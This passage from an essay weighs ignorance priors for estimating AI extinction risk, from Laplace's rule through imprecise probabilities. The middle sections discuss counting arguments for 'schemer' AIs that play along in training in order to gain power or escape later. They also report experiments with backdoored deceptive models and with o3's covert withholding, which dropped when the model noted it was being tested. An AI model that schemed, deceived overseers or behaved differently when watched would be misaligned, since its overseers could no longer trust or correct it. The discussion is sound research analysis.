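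MacAskill pointed out that they were assigning priors to different propositions. Ord's was about whether an irreversible event happens this century, while his own was about whether we are at the most influential time. He also thought that Ord's method gave the wrong answers to similar questions. Suppose there will only ever be three people, and each uses the rule to work out the probability that she is the strongest. The first is the strongest with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/2 × 1/3, and the third with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. These add up to 3/4, although one of the three must be the strongest. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where one occurrence rules out later ones, or where we have no idea how many people there will be.

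MacAskill's other objections are harder to answer. The rule gives different results if we start counting at the industrial revolution, at the origin of our species or at the origin of mammals. It also shows partition dependence again, because if we apply it separately to the permanent triumph of utilitarian, Kantian and fascist values, each gets the same probability as the triumph of any values at all.

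Ord accepted that having too many hypotheses was a problem. He suggested starting from some other prior for each kind of event, for instance by estimating the period over which it would have a 50% chance of happening. The rule would then only update that prior as time passes without the event, and would no longer act as a principle of indifference. His suggestion closely resembles Davidson's method, and both leave the choice of starting point to judgment.

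Ord found MacAskill's prior suspicious because it left almost no chance of extinction in the next century, even after updating on the evidence. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) later criticised both of MacAskill's main arguments and found his definition of an influential time ambiguous.

The record counts against the uniform prior. If all values of the chance per century had been equally likely, the probability of 2,000 centuries without the event would have been only 1/2,001. Ord conceded that this reflects poorly on the prior but didn't think it ruled the prior out. MacAskill suggested spreading our credence over several priors and updating on the record, which would favour those that make the event very rare.

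The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had proposed a rule that works like a simple case of this. According to *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, he put the probability that an unbroken run continues at

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 3)/(n + 2)

If we give half our credence to the event being impossible and spread the other half evenly over r, its chance in each trial, then after n trials without the event its chance in the next one is 1/(n + 2)². After 2,000 centuries without the event, that is about 1 in 4 million for the next century. For extinction by AI, counted from 1956, the probability by 2100 falls from 51% under the uniform prior to 0.7%. This prior may seem no less modest than the uniform prior, which gives r = 0 a probability of zero.

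Defenders of the rule answer that its results are only starting points. Davidson describes his output as a prior that other evidence can change, and nobody in these discussions proposes stopping at the rule's figure. This is a fair defence, but the starting point still affects how much evidence is needed to reach a given conclusion. Someone who counts from the origin of our species starts with a 0.025% probability of extinction by AI, and would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 4,000 to reach the 51% that someone counting from 1956 starts with.

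### What survivors can learn from surviving

Extinction differs from earthquakes in that nobody would be left to record it. In the toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), a catastrophe happens with probability P, and humans or their ancestors survive it with probability Q. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, then out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no catastrophe and 5 have one that leaves survivors. So 5 of the 55 worlds with historians, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their history. Historians who took 9% as the true rate would underestimate the danger. For extinction, Q is zero, so historians would never find a case.

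Anyone who consults the record of human survival is certain to find no extinction in it, whatever the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect in *Anthropic shadow* (2010). If they are right, the rule of succession may not be able to use the record at all, because every level of risk makes the record equally probable and the posterior is the same as the prior.

One response is to look for evidence unaffected by the selection. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, considered disasters that would destroy whole planets. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. Earth formed rather late, so such disasters must be rare.

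Another response is to measure how large the bias could be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, studied natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes without using an ignorance prior. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and they asked which rates would make our survival too improbable. Compared with a negligible rate, a rate above 1 in 14,000 per year makes it less than a millionth as probable that *Homo sapiens* would survive 200,000 years, and a rate above 1 in 87,000 makes it less than a tenth as probable.

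They then supposed that early humans needed some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small. Where extinction is frequent, the few populations that reach the step before dying out must have done so unusually fast, so their records are short. With extinctions about once every 1,000 years, a typical record would be about 1,000 years long, however slowly the step usually comes, but ours is 200,000 years long. Correcting for this selection changed the upper bounds by less than a factor of two.

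The exception is a step that always takes the same time, say 195,000 years. Every observer then has a history at least that long, and only the remaining 5,000 years provide evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this implausible because biological and cultural change always involves some chance.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that the anthropic shadow biases our estimates, and a good argument supports him. If a man plays Russian roulette with a revolver that may or may not be loaded, and is still alive after twenty pulls of the trigger, he has excellent evidence that the gun is empty, even though he could never have observed his own death. A bystander, who would have lived to see either result, would draw the same conclusion from the twenty clicks.

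The guarantee from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doesn't cover dangers that our ancestors didn't face, such as AI. For AI, the shortness of the record is a bigger problem than selection. Even if every year since 1956 counts in full, humanity would have had a 49% chance of surviving until today with a constant 1% yearly risk of extinction by AI, and a 93% chance with a 0.1% risk. Seventy years without extinction therefore favour the lower rate by less than 2 to 1, although the higher rate implies a 52% chance of extinction by 2100 and the lower one only 7%.

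## Counting arguments: ignorance as a reason to expect catastrophe

Seventy years without an extinction are such weak evidence about the danger from AI that our estimate of it depends mostly on our prior. Some of the people who worry most about AI think that ignorance itself justifies a high prior, because there are vastly more ways for things to go badly than well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long predicted that superintelligence will kill everyone, defended this reasoning in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected that Yudkowsky's theory predicted the end of humanity but almost nothing about the years before it. Yudkowsky replied by describing someone who gives her lottery ticket a one-half chance of winning because it must either win or lose. When a friend tells her the chance is tiny, she wonders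 how he can be so sure, since he knows no more than she does about which numbers will come up. The difference, according to Yudkowsky, is that "you are putting your maximum entropy over a different probability space".

In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, there are about 14 million possible tickets. Maximum entropy gives a ticket one chance in 14 million of winning if we list the possible tickets, but one half if we list only the two results, winning and losing. Everyone agrees that the list of tickets is the right one. Counting arguments for doom apply the same reasoning to the future. In place of tickets, they count possible arrangements of matter, or possible goals for a superintelligent AI, and humans survive under very few of them.

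### Goals that leave no room for people

The version about matter is already in doubt because it also implies that humanity will almost certainly disappear within a week, even without AI. The more serious version, about goals, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, knowing that an AI is intelligent tells us very little about its goals.

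Yudkowsky told Patel that he could pick a utility function (a rule that scores every possible state of the world) at random and get one incompatible with human existence. An AI that wanted only to predict text, for example, would prefer a universe in which text is as predictable as possible, and such a universe has no people. Patel suggested that the AI might keep humans alive to have more human writing to learn from. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would not need to predict humans once they were gone.

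He treated kinder motives the same way, asking what else would satisfy each one and finding something that didn't give people what they want. An AI that liked to preserve old forms of life might be just as happy with bacteria, might recreate the humans of 50,000 years ago, or might make us live the same day over and over.

This is the best part of the case because it doesn't require all goals to be equally probable, only that goals with good outcomes make up a small share of any plausible list. The earlier lists of AI outcomes could give a probability of catastrophe almost anywhere between 0 and 1. But if Yudkowsky is right about goals, no reasonable list of them would make survival likely.

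The lottery is a less convincing comparison. We spread our probability evenly over the tickets because we know that a machine mixes the balls thoroughly, and because the organisers have records of many draws. We have no comparable mechanism or records for the goals of superintelligent AIs, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that we do. He said that the ideal prior would belong to an alien who had watched 10,000 planets build AI and knew where training usually leads, and that we are guessing much more blindly. Nobody has that reference class, so he uses an even spread as a substitute.

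Patel assumed by default that things stay as they are unless we have very good reasons to think otherwise. Yudkowsky replied that everything Patel calls normal is a brief flash in a universe 13.8 billion years old, and that someone 20,000 years ago could have pointed to many things that had stayed the same until then but that intelligence later changed. That is a good answer to anyone who expects the future to look like the present. But a history full of change doesn't show that the next change will resemble a random draw from a list of goals.

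### Ignorance and aim

Adele Lopez tried to base the argument on physics in *AGI*, an unfinished public draft meant to show that "our ignorance about AGI implies near-certain doom". Lopez treats entropy as a measure of an observer's uncertainty and points out that this uncertainty limits what the observer can do. If the molecules in a hot object are mostly vibrating back and forth in one direction, an engineer who knows this can build a device that extracts more work from the object than any ordinary heat engine could, while an engineer who knows only the temperature cannot.

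Lopez then divides anything that steers the world into three parts: one that models the surroundings, one that uses the model to extract work, and one that directs the work towards particular changes. A gas heater, for example, warms a room only because its design builds in knowledge of where the gas line is and what the gas is made of.

Lopez's draft seems to be leading to the argument that finding a rare kind of AI takes information. If only one in 2ⁿ possible AIs would leave room for humans, finding one takes n bits of information, each of which halves the possibilities. People who don't know how their AI works would seem to have few of those bits. But the section "Why Orthogonality?", where Lopez would have had to explain why it is hard to give an AI particular goals, is empty.

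Lopez's own example also suggests an objection. As the draft notes, a gas heater works even when nobody is around to model it. Its owner may know nothing about combustion and still have a warm room, because the information is in the heater's design. Similarly, an AI's training may contain a great deal of information about what people want, even if nobody can say how the trained system represents it.

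### Counting only the models that pass

Simple counting arguments leave out the training process. Developers train a neural network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each meant to improve its score on the training tasks, so the AI's goals aren't picked at random. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes this point by noting that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but it would be silly to conclude that nobody can build one. He then examines a version of the argument that counts only the models that do well in training.

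Carlsmith writes about "schemers", AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose trainers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It may score well because it wants coins within those ten minutes, because it wants the reward itself, or because it wants something that nearly always comes with the coins. All these goals are fairly specific. But a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time could also score well, if only it understood that training might change its goal if it did badly, and that playing along now could give it the power to make paperclips later. The same is true of a model that wants staples, or happiness. Schemers can therefore have far more goals than the other high-scoring models, so, according to the argument, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer, other things equal.

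Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, has made versions of this argument. Carlsmith also mentions a related argument by Mark Xu, that any powerful AI will pursue many things as means to its final goal, so for any particular thing, most of the AIs that pursue it will do so as a means. Similarly, almost everyone who pursues money wants it for something else.

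Carlsmith calls the inference from "there are more schemers" to "we will probably get a schemer" the *strict* counting argument, and he doesn't endorse it. It assumes that SGD is equally likely to arrive at any individual model that scores well, but SGD may favor some kinds of model over others. For instance, a schemer has to think about its long-term plan and look out for chances to escape, and this extra thinking may lower its score. Carlsmith compares predicting which model SGD produces to guessing where Bob went to eat. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican one.

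Carlsmith also shows that a huge ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals may matter little. Suppose the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and each step of SGD can cut the possible goals at least in half. Then 100 steps are enough to overcome the ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million. Carlsmith made up the 2¹⁰⁰, and the calculation assumes that the steps favour goals that aren't schemer-like. If a schemer scores as well as an honest model, SGD doesn't favour the honest one, so the 100 steps help only if scheming has some disadvantage in training.

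He does find a *hazy* counting argument persuasive. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason why training won't produce one, the possibility should get substantial weight. He calls this "unprincipled and informal". The number of goals still matters to the argument, since he wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a model performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, which requires one odd goal in particular. He also worries that he takes scheming seriously partly because the people around him talk about it so much.

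He puts the probability that a model will scheme at about 25%, given that it pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than humans and was trained with fairly standard methods. This is the probability of a motive, not a P(doom), because an AI could scheme and fail.

Like the earlier lists, this one gives different answers depending on how we divide it. Carlsmith's analysis has four kinds of model that score well. Indifference between them gives schemers 25%, which matches his own figure, although he doesn't derive it that way. If we divide the models only into schemers and others, indifference gives 50%. If we divide them by individual goals, it gives almost 100%.

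### The networks that should have failed

In February 2024 the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope tried to show that this style of argument is unsound by using it to prove something false. A network *overfits* if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. There are far more ways to get the new examples wrong than right, so far more networks overfit than generalise. By the reasoning of the strict argument, we should therefore expect SGD to produce a network that overfits.

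They illustrate this with a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems (10,000 × 10,000), and each has 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. So the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Experimenters trained the network on only 992 problems. With the correct answers to those fixed, the number of ways to answer the rest still has about 430 million digits.

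By a rough calculation, only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these ways to answer would get even half of the new problems right. Someone who gave every way to answer the same probability would be practically certain that the network would fail. But networks trained on this task do learn to solve new problems.

The counting argument also suggests that bigger networks should overfit more, because they can represent more functions. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better. Networks that overfit do exist, so this result needs another explanation. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some by rewarding a network for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Their parameters were often close to those of the network that ordinary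 SGD found, which scored 98.5% on new examples.

Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments fail because they apply the principle of indifference to a process whose outcomes aren't equally likely. They add that coins and dice don't justify the principle, since people make them to land evenly. They make the same criticism of the hazy argument, noting that there are also "lots of ways" for a network to overfit. They put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

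The overfitting example alone doesn't justify that figure. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but gives us no reason to think it nearly impossible. Belrose and Pope separately argue that deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of strategic reasoning hard to learn. They also argue that networks tend towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. These claims might be right, but they rest on a theory of how networks learn rather than on an argument about ignorance.

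### Whether overfitting deserved any weight

Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about how SGD behaves should have given overfitting a good deal of weight, and that this wasn't necessarily a mistake just because the prediction turned out false. He returned to Bob, who now lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Then we learn that last week he chose among a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and went golfing. Counting the options would have misled us about which activity he chose, but it would be strange to conclude from this that he probably didn't eat Chinese food.

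The probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if we are indifferent between restaurants and one third if we are indifferent between cuisines. Carlsmith's "hefty" probability falls somewhere in this range, and he doesn't claim to know exactly where.

The reply works much better for the hazy argument than for the strict one. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave overfitting 50% would have lost 0.69 points when the network learned to add. A forecaster who believed the count and gave success a probability of one in 10 to the power of 185 million would have lost about 426 million points. The second loss is strong evidence against treating SGD as an even draw from the possible functions, while the first is evidence of very little.

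Carlsmith also asked what we should learn from the success of neural networks. If SGD avoids overfitting because it prefers networks of some type, we need to know what that type is and whether schemers belong to it. A schemer is consistent in the sense that it pursues the same goal in training and in use. If the type is "simple", schemers might have an advantage, because they can have the simplest goals. He also asked what Belrose and Pope would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 people is a murderer and we have no other evidence, almost everyone thinks each person has a roughly 0.1% probability of being guilty, although nobody designed the town to work like a die.

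This last point is hard to dismiss, but the town is an easy case because its people are already separate individuals and we know there is exactly one murderer. An AI's possible goals don't come already divided into items we can count. Carlsmith himself notes that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs a measure instead of a count.

### What to count

Hubinger accepted that counting functions gives the wrong answer for overfitting, and argued that we should instead count the programs that compute them. Suppose the training data are points on a line, and consider all programs of 100 bits. If 20 bits are enough to describe the line, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ of the programs continue the line. A program that memorises the points has to store them, which might take 60 bits. That leaves 40 bits to determine what it does elsewhere, so there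 are only 2⁴⁰ such programs, counting every way they could behave between the points. Programs that generalise therefore outnumber the others by 2⁴⁰ to 1. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how counting can predict that networks generalise when functions with short descriptions get more weight.

This makes counting a sound method again, but it makes the argument for schemers much harder to check, because we now have to know how many settings of a network's parameters produce a schemer and how many produce something else. Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the parameters well enough to do this. The researcher Alex Turner thinks there is no argument to answer until somebody does this count. He once wrote two papers on why many goals lead to seeking power, and now calls them irrelevant counting arguments.

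A defender of counting arguments could appeal to Huemer's restriction, under which indifference applies only to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. If an AI has a goal that explains its behaviour, we might be indifferent between goals but not between behaviours. Counting would then fail for overfitting, which concerns behaviour, but still work for scheming, which depends on the AI's goals.

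Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they argue against this route anyway. They argue that an AI learns many habits that suit different situations, and that a "goal" is our summary of them. Their example is a hospital planner in which a language model proposes several operation plans and a second program picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The system could be described as having the goal of avoiding lawsuits. If it searched through a huge number of plans, though, they expect it would pick something useless that happens to fool the second program, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery.

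The planner shows that a part we label "objective" may not be what the whole system pursues. But it is a very simple system, and Carlsmith's claim is limited to AIs that pursue goals about as coherently as people do. He pointed out that when someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there, the goal helps to explain the purchase. If future AIs plan in this way, their goals may be basic enough for Huemer's rule, but we would still have to decide how to list them.

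### Legs

In 2026, a participant in a seminar on superintelligence revived the argument by comparing counting arguments to Bertrand's chord problem. An AI is enormously complicated, the participant wrote, and describing it by its goal is like drawing a globe on a flat map. On a common kind of world map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Similarly, the share of AIs that seem dangerous may depend on which simplified description we use.

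A reader objected that this only moves the problem. There may be many ways to describe the possible AIs, but under nearly all of them, AIs that care about human happiness are rare, and making them common would require putting a lot of specific information into the description. The reader's example was a network like an early language model but unimaginably larger. Some settings of its parameters would make it superintelligent, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those would make it friendly.

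The author granted that this was a more reasonable place to start, but gave a counterexample from biology. Of all the DNA that could produce an organism at least as clever as a mouse, almost none would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Counting alone would therefore never lead us to expect a clever animal with legs. Evolution produced them anyway, because it doesn't draw at random and legs are useful. The author concluded that we don't know how hard it is to set up a selection process that makes "don't kill us" as common as legs.

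Gyges develops the same comparison at length in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Creationists calculate that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance, but they ignore that each step of evolution starts from something that already works. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so one can fairly easily evolve from the other, even though getting either from scratch would be nearly impossible. Developers also build new AIs from similar earlier ones, and they train them on text full of human concerns. Gyges therefore thinks that "minds in general" are irrelevant, and that it is hard to see how small steps could suddenly go very wrong unless researchers badly misjudge what they have.

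But researchers would misjudge a schemer, because it behaves well while it is being trained. Natural selection could favour legs because an animal without them moves differently. If training scores friendliness and successful pretence equally, the comparison with legs shows only that training will make friendly *behaviour* common.

Evolution also provides an example for the other side, since it selected humans for reproduction and we invented ice cream and condoms. Yudkowsky used both inventions in his interview with Patel to argue that when a selected creature gets more options, it stops doing what it was selected for. Gyges claims that people who expect certain doom have no real reason apart from counting. The human example is a reason of another kind, although a single species is a tiny sample. It doesn't depend on the size of the space of goals, so it is an inductive argument.

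The reader in the 2026 exchange illustrated how little the count matters with what the reader called the first numbers that came to mind. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly might be 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. If developers first trained it on human text, the chance might rise to about 20%, and further training might raise it to about 50%. Even with such rough numbers, someone who believes in the count ends up with a probability that depends almost entirely on training.

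### Evidence from trained models

In early 2024, Hubinger's group reported that they had trained language models to behave badly when a particular cue appeared. Some of the models also reasoned deceptively in writing before they answered. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour from the larger models. Hubinger regards this as by far the best evidence so far on whether safety training would remove deception. Turner thinks it shows very little about scheming, because the researchers put the behaviour there. The experiment is evidence that a schemer could survive safety training, but it doesn't show how often training would produce one.

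Tests of ordinary models give more direct evidence on that question. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, in about 13% of test cases. Training against this reduced the rate to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and they took fewer covert actions when they did.

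Such results are hard to interpret because a schemer tries to pass. Suppose the probability that a model is a schemer starts at Carlsmith's 25%, and a schemer passes some test 95% of the time while an honest model passes 99% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is a schemer falls only to about 24%. If it fails, the probability rises to about 62%, because a schemer is five times as likely to fail. Even a failure may have a more ordinary explanation, since, as Carlsmith points out, a model that only wants a high score on the current task may also deceive its overseers, without any plan to gain power later.

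Researchers can improve on these numbers by making tests that a model can't recognise, or by examining its internal workings. Each improvement makes the dispute depend less on counting, since it provides evidence about particular trained models. That evidence is limited, though, because Hubinger's main worry is a superintelligence that nobody has built yet.

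## Answering ignorance with a range instead of a number

The principle of indifference has given conflicting probabilities for books, cubes and AI catastrophes. Norton traces the contradictions to the further assumption that degrees of belief must be probabilities. He regards the principle itself, which critics usually blame, as almost a platitude.

### Equal belief in a whole and in its parts

Norton takes an example from Keynes in which we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. We have no reason to favour any of the three, so we believe each to the same degree, I. If we are ignorant enough, we also have no reason to favour either France or the British Isles (Ireland and Great Britain together), so we believe both equally. Our belief in France is still I, so our belief in the British Isles is also I, the same as our belief in each of its two parts.

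Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability of the British Isles is the sum of the probabilities of Ireland and Great Britain, and I = I + I only if I is zero. But then all three countries would have a probability of zero, although the man must come from one of them. Norton concludes that under complete ignorance belief has only three values: certainty for what must be true, complete disbelief for what can't be true, and I for everything else.

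He reaches the same result by swapping claims with their denials. Suppose we are waiting for a coded message about land and sea, and there are two codebooks. Each code number stands for a claim in the first book and for the denial of that claim in the second. If we know nothing about land or sea, it shouldn't matter to us which book is in use, so we should believe every possible message exactly as much as its denial. A probability of one half does this for a single message. But "land and sea", "land but no sea" and "sea but no land" would each need a probability of one half, which is impossible because at most one of them can be true.

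Applied to AI, complete ignorance in Norton's sense means believing in a catastrophe exactly as much as in a catastrophe that happens on a Tuesday. That sounds absurd because we know that Tuesday is one of seven days and that nothing makes disasters less likely on Tuesdays. Such ignorance is much rarer than not knowing what to expect.

Norton's state of ignorance is also very hard to leave. In an earlier version of the paper, he asks what would happen if we were ignorant about 1,000 outcomes and then learned that one of the first 999 had occurred. Under Bayes' theorem, we would divide our old belief in outcome 1 by our old belief in the whole group. Both have the same value, I, so we would become certain of outcome 1, and by the same reasoning of outcome 2. Norton therefore gives up Bayesian updating for this state, as well as the rule that probabilities add. He thinks the state suits some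 physical systems governed by chance. But a policymaker who asked for the probability of a catastrophe would get only the value I, and could not use evidence to update it in the usual way.

### Belief and plausibility

Another option is to give two numbers, the ends of a range, as in the theory Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn (2026) recommends this theory for AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Lohn is a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises policymakers.

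He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The *belief* in a star is the share of the evidence that supports it, which is 1/6 because we know of only one star. The *plausibility* of a star is the share that remains after we subtract the evidence against it, which is 4/6 because two sides are blank. The gap between the two comes from the three sides we haven't seen.

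If each unseen side must be either starred or blank, indifference gives it a one-half probability of having a star, and the probability of rolling a star is (1 + 3 × ½)/6, or 5/12. If an unseen side might also have a circle, its probability of having a star is one third, and the probability of rolling a star falls to 1/3. With ten possible markings, it would be about 22%. Belief and plausibility stay at 1/6 and 4/6 however many markings we list, so they don't have this kind of partition dependence.

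Lohn also gets a probability of 1/3, but he gets it from the visible sides, one in three of which has a star. In general, he divides the belief in an outcome by the sum of the beliefs for and against it, leaving ignorance out. He says this effectively treats ignorance as a uniform prior of 0.5. That isn't quite right, since splitting the ignorance equally between the two would give 5/12.

Norton complains that in this theory a belief of zero in a claim can mean either that we are ignorant or that we are sure the claim is false, depending on whether our belief in its denial is 0 or 1. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reports belief alone. Lohn avoids it by writing three numbers that add up to 1: certainty in the outcome, certainty against it, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

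### Two more questions for experts

Lohn uses these triplets to show that the same P(doom) can reflect very different amounts of evidence. In one study, a group concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%. The 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], for someone who thinks she has all the relevant evidence and that three quarters of it points to safety. It could also come from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], for someone who has hardly any evidence. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first person and 99.7% for the second.

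The two groups might even agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. With [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the skeptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned, both have a belief of 0.05% and differ only in how much evidence they see against a catastrophe. Lohn thinks the groups' beliefs probably did differ, judging from the reasons they gave, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it.

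He therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He expects the answers to show where experts really disagree. He also warns that so much ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high plausibilities, which could motivate more aggressive policy.

These are good questions, and they cost almost nothing to ask. The arithmetic that follows is less reliable. Suppose two experts say they are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. To combine them, an analyst must decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and which rule to use when the experts conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn works through the possibilities:

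| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, from experts judged 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, from experts judged 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

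So the same two statements can support a belief of 3% or 32%. Dempster's rule can also give badly wrong results when experts disagree strongly. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows 1% for a brain tumour. The rule gives a 100% belief that the patient has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors allow.

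Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results. He says policymakers should be as skeptical of experts' beliefs as of their probabilities, since both are attempts to quantify the unknowable. He says he is aiming more for clearer communication than for accuracy. Anyone can check the triplet for the die by counting sides, but the triplet for AI has to come from an expert because there is nothing to count.

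### A bag of marbles

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), the statistician Peter Walley shows how to get a range of probabilities from a record of observations without asking an expert. He considers drawing coloured marbles from a bag whose contents are completely unknown, so we may not even be able to list the colours. He therefore requires that our conclusions from the draws not depend on which list of colours we use.

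The usual priors for such a problem amount to adding imaginary draws to the real ones. If we add s imaginary draws, and a share t of them are red, then after n real draws, a of them red, the probability that the next marble is red is

(a + st)/(n + s)

Laplace's rule for two outcomes is the case where s is 2 and t is one half. Walley fixes s but keeps every prior with t between 0 and 1, and updates them all by Bayes' theorem. The probability of red on the next draw then ranges from a/(n + s) when t is near 0 to (a + s)/(n + s) when t is near 1. Before any draws, the range is 0 to 1.

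Suppose one of the first six marbles is red. With s = 1, Walley's range for the probability of red on the next draw is 1/7 to 2/7 (about 14% to 29%), however many colours we list. Laplace's approach, which adds one imaginary marble of each listed colour, gives 25% if we list red and not red, 22% if we list three colours and 12.5% if we list ten.

If we apply his model to the 70 years since 1956, in which AI has not wiped out humanity, the chance that it does so next year ranges from 0 to s/(70 + s). The upper limit is about 1.4% for s = 1 and 2.8% for s = 2. Dividing the catastrophe into ten kinds doesn't change this range, but it would raise Laplace's answer from 1.4% to 12.3% if we added one imaginary year for each kind and one for a year without catastrophe.

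For the period to 2100, the same model gives a range of 0 to 51% with s = 1 and 0 to 76% with s = 2. With s = 1, the upper limit is m/(n + m), where m is the number of years ahead. Sevilla and Erdil reached the same formula by making trials very short. So the limit is the same whether we count in months or years.

Walley's model still requires choosing when the record starts, and that choice matters as much as it did for Laplace's rule, because with s = 1 the upper limits are almost the same as that rule's probabilities. The model hardly changes those probabilities except to add that the true figure might be anything below them. It also assumes that the order of the years is irrelevant, so a quiet year in 1960 counts as much as one in 2025.

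We also have to choose s. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains that s is the number of observations needed to halve the width of the range. If s is close to 0, a single red marble makes us nearly certain that all the marbles are red. If s grows without limit, the range stays at 0 to 1 however many marbles we draw. Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2.

There is an argument for setting s to at least 1. Suppose that a process succeeds in eight of ten trials, and we test whether its true success rate is no more than one half. Standard methods, both Bayesian and non-Bayesian, give results from about 1.1% to 5.5%, depending on conventions that statisticians dispute. Walley's model with s = 1 gives exactly this range. A skeptic who accepts any of the standard methods can therefore accept the range, though this argument establishes only a minimum for s.

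### Ranges that never narrow

Walley's range narrows with evidence because he excludes priors that evidence would barely change. With s = 1, once the first marble drawn is red, every prior in his set gives a probability of at least one half that the next will be red. That is a substantial assumption about a bag we supposedly know nothing about.

If we represent total ignorance by admitting every prior probability of catastrophe strictly between 0 and 1, no evidence short of proof can change the range. Suppose we find evidence that is 1,000 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A prior of one in a million rises to about 0.1%, but a prior of one in a trillion rises only to one in a billion, and we have admitted still smaller priors. Every value between 0 and 1 is still the posterior of some prior, so the range is the same as before.

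New evidence can even widen a range. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White described a puzzle that works with any claim we know nothing about, such as Jevons's "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive". A friend who knows the truth takes a fair coin and writes "positive" on one side and "not positive" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. She paints over the coin so that we can't tell heads from tails, then tosses it, and it lands showing "positive".

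Before the toss, our credence in heads was exactly one half, and our credence that the coefficient is positive was, say, the whole range from 0 to 1. Seeing the word "positive" is no evidence about the coefficient, because that word would come up half the time whether or not the coefficient was positive. But we now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the coefficient is positive, so the two must have the same credence. Our credence in heads has spread from one half to the whole range. It would have spread the same way if the coin had shown "not positive", so we could have predicted this before the toss.

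White thought that seeing the word couldn't be a reason to change our credence in heads. If so, our credence in the claim must have been one half from the start, as Jevons had said. But the same argument would give a book we haven't seen a probability of one half each of being red, black and blue, which is the contradiction the principle of indifference already faced.

The weak step is the assumption that the word is irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. If we had been 90% sure that the coefficient was positive, seeing "positive" should have made us 90% sure of heads. The word is evidence about the coin, and its strength depends on our credence that the coefficient is positive. If that credence is unknown, so is the strength of the evidence, and a wide range for the probability of heads seems reasonable.

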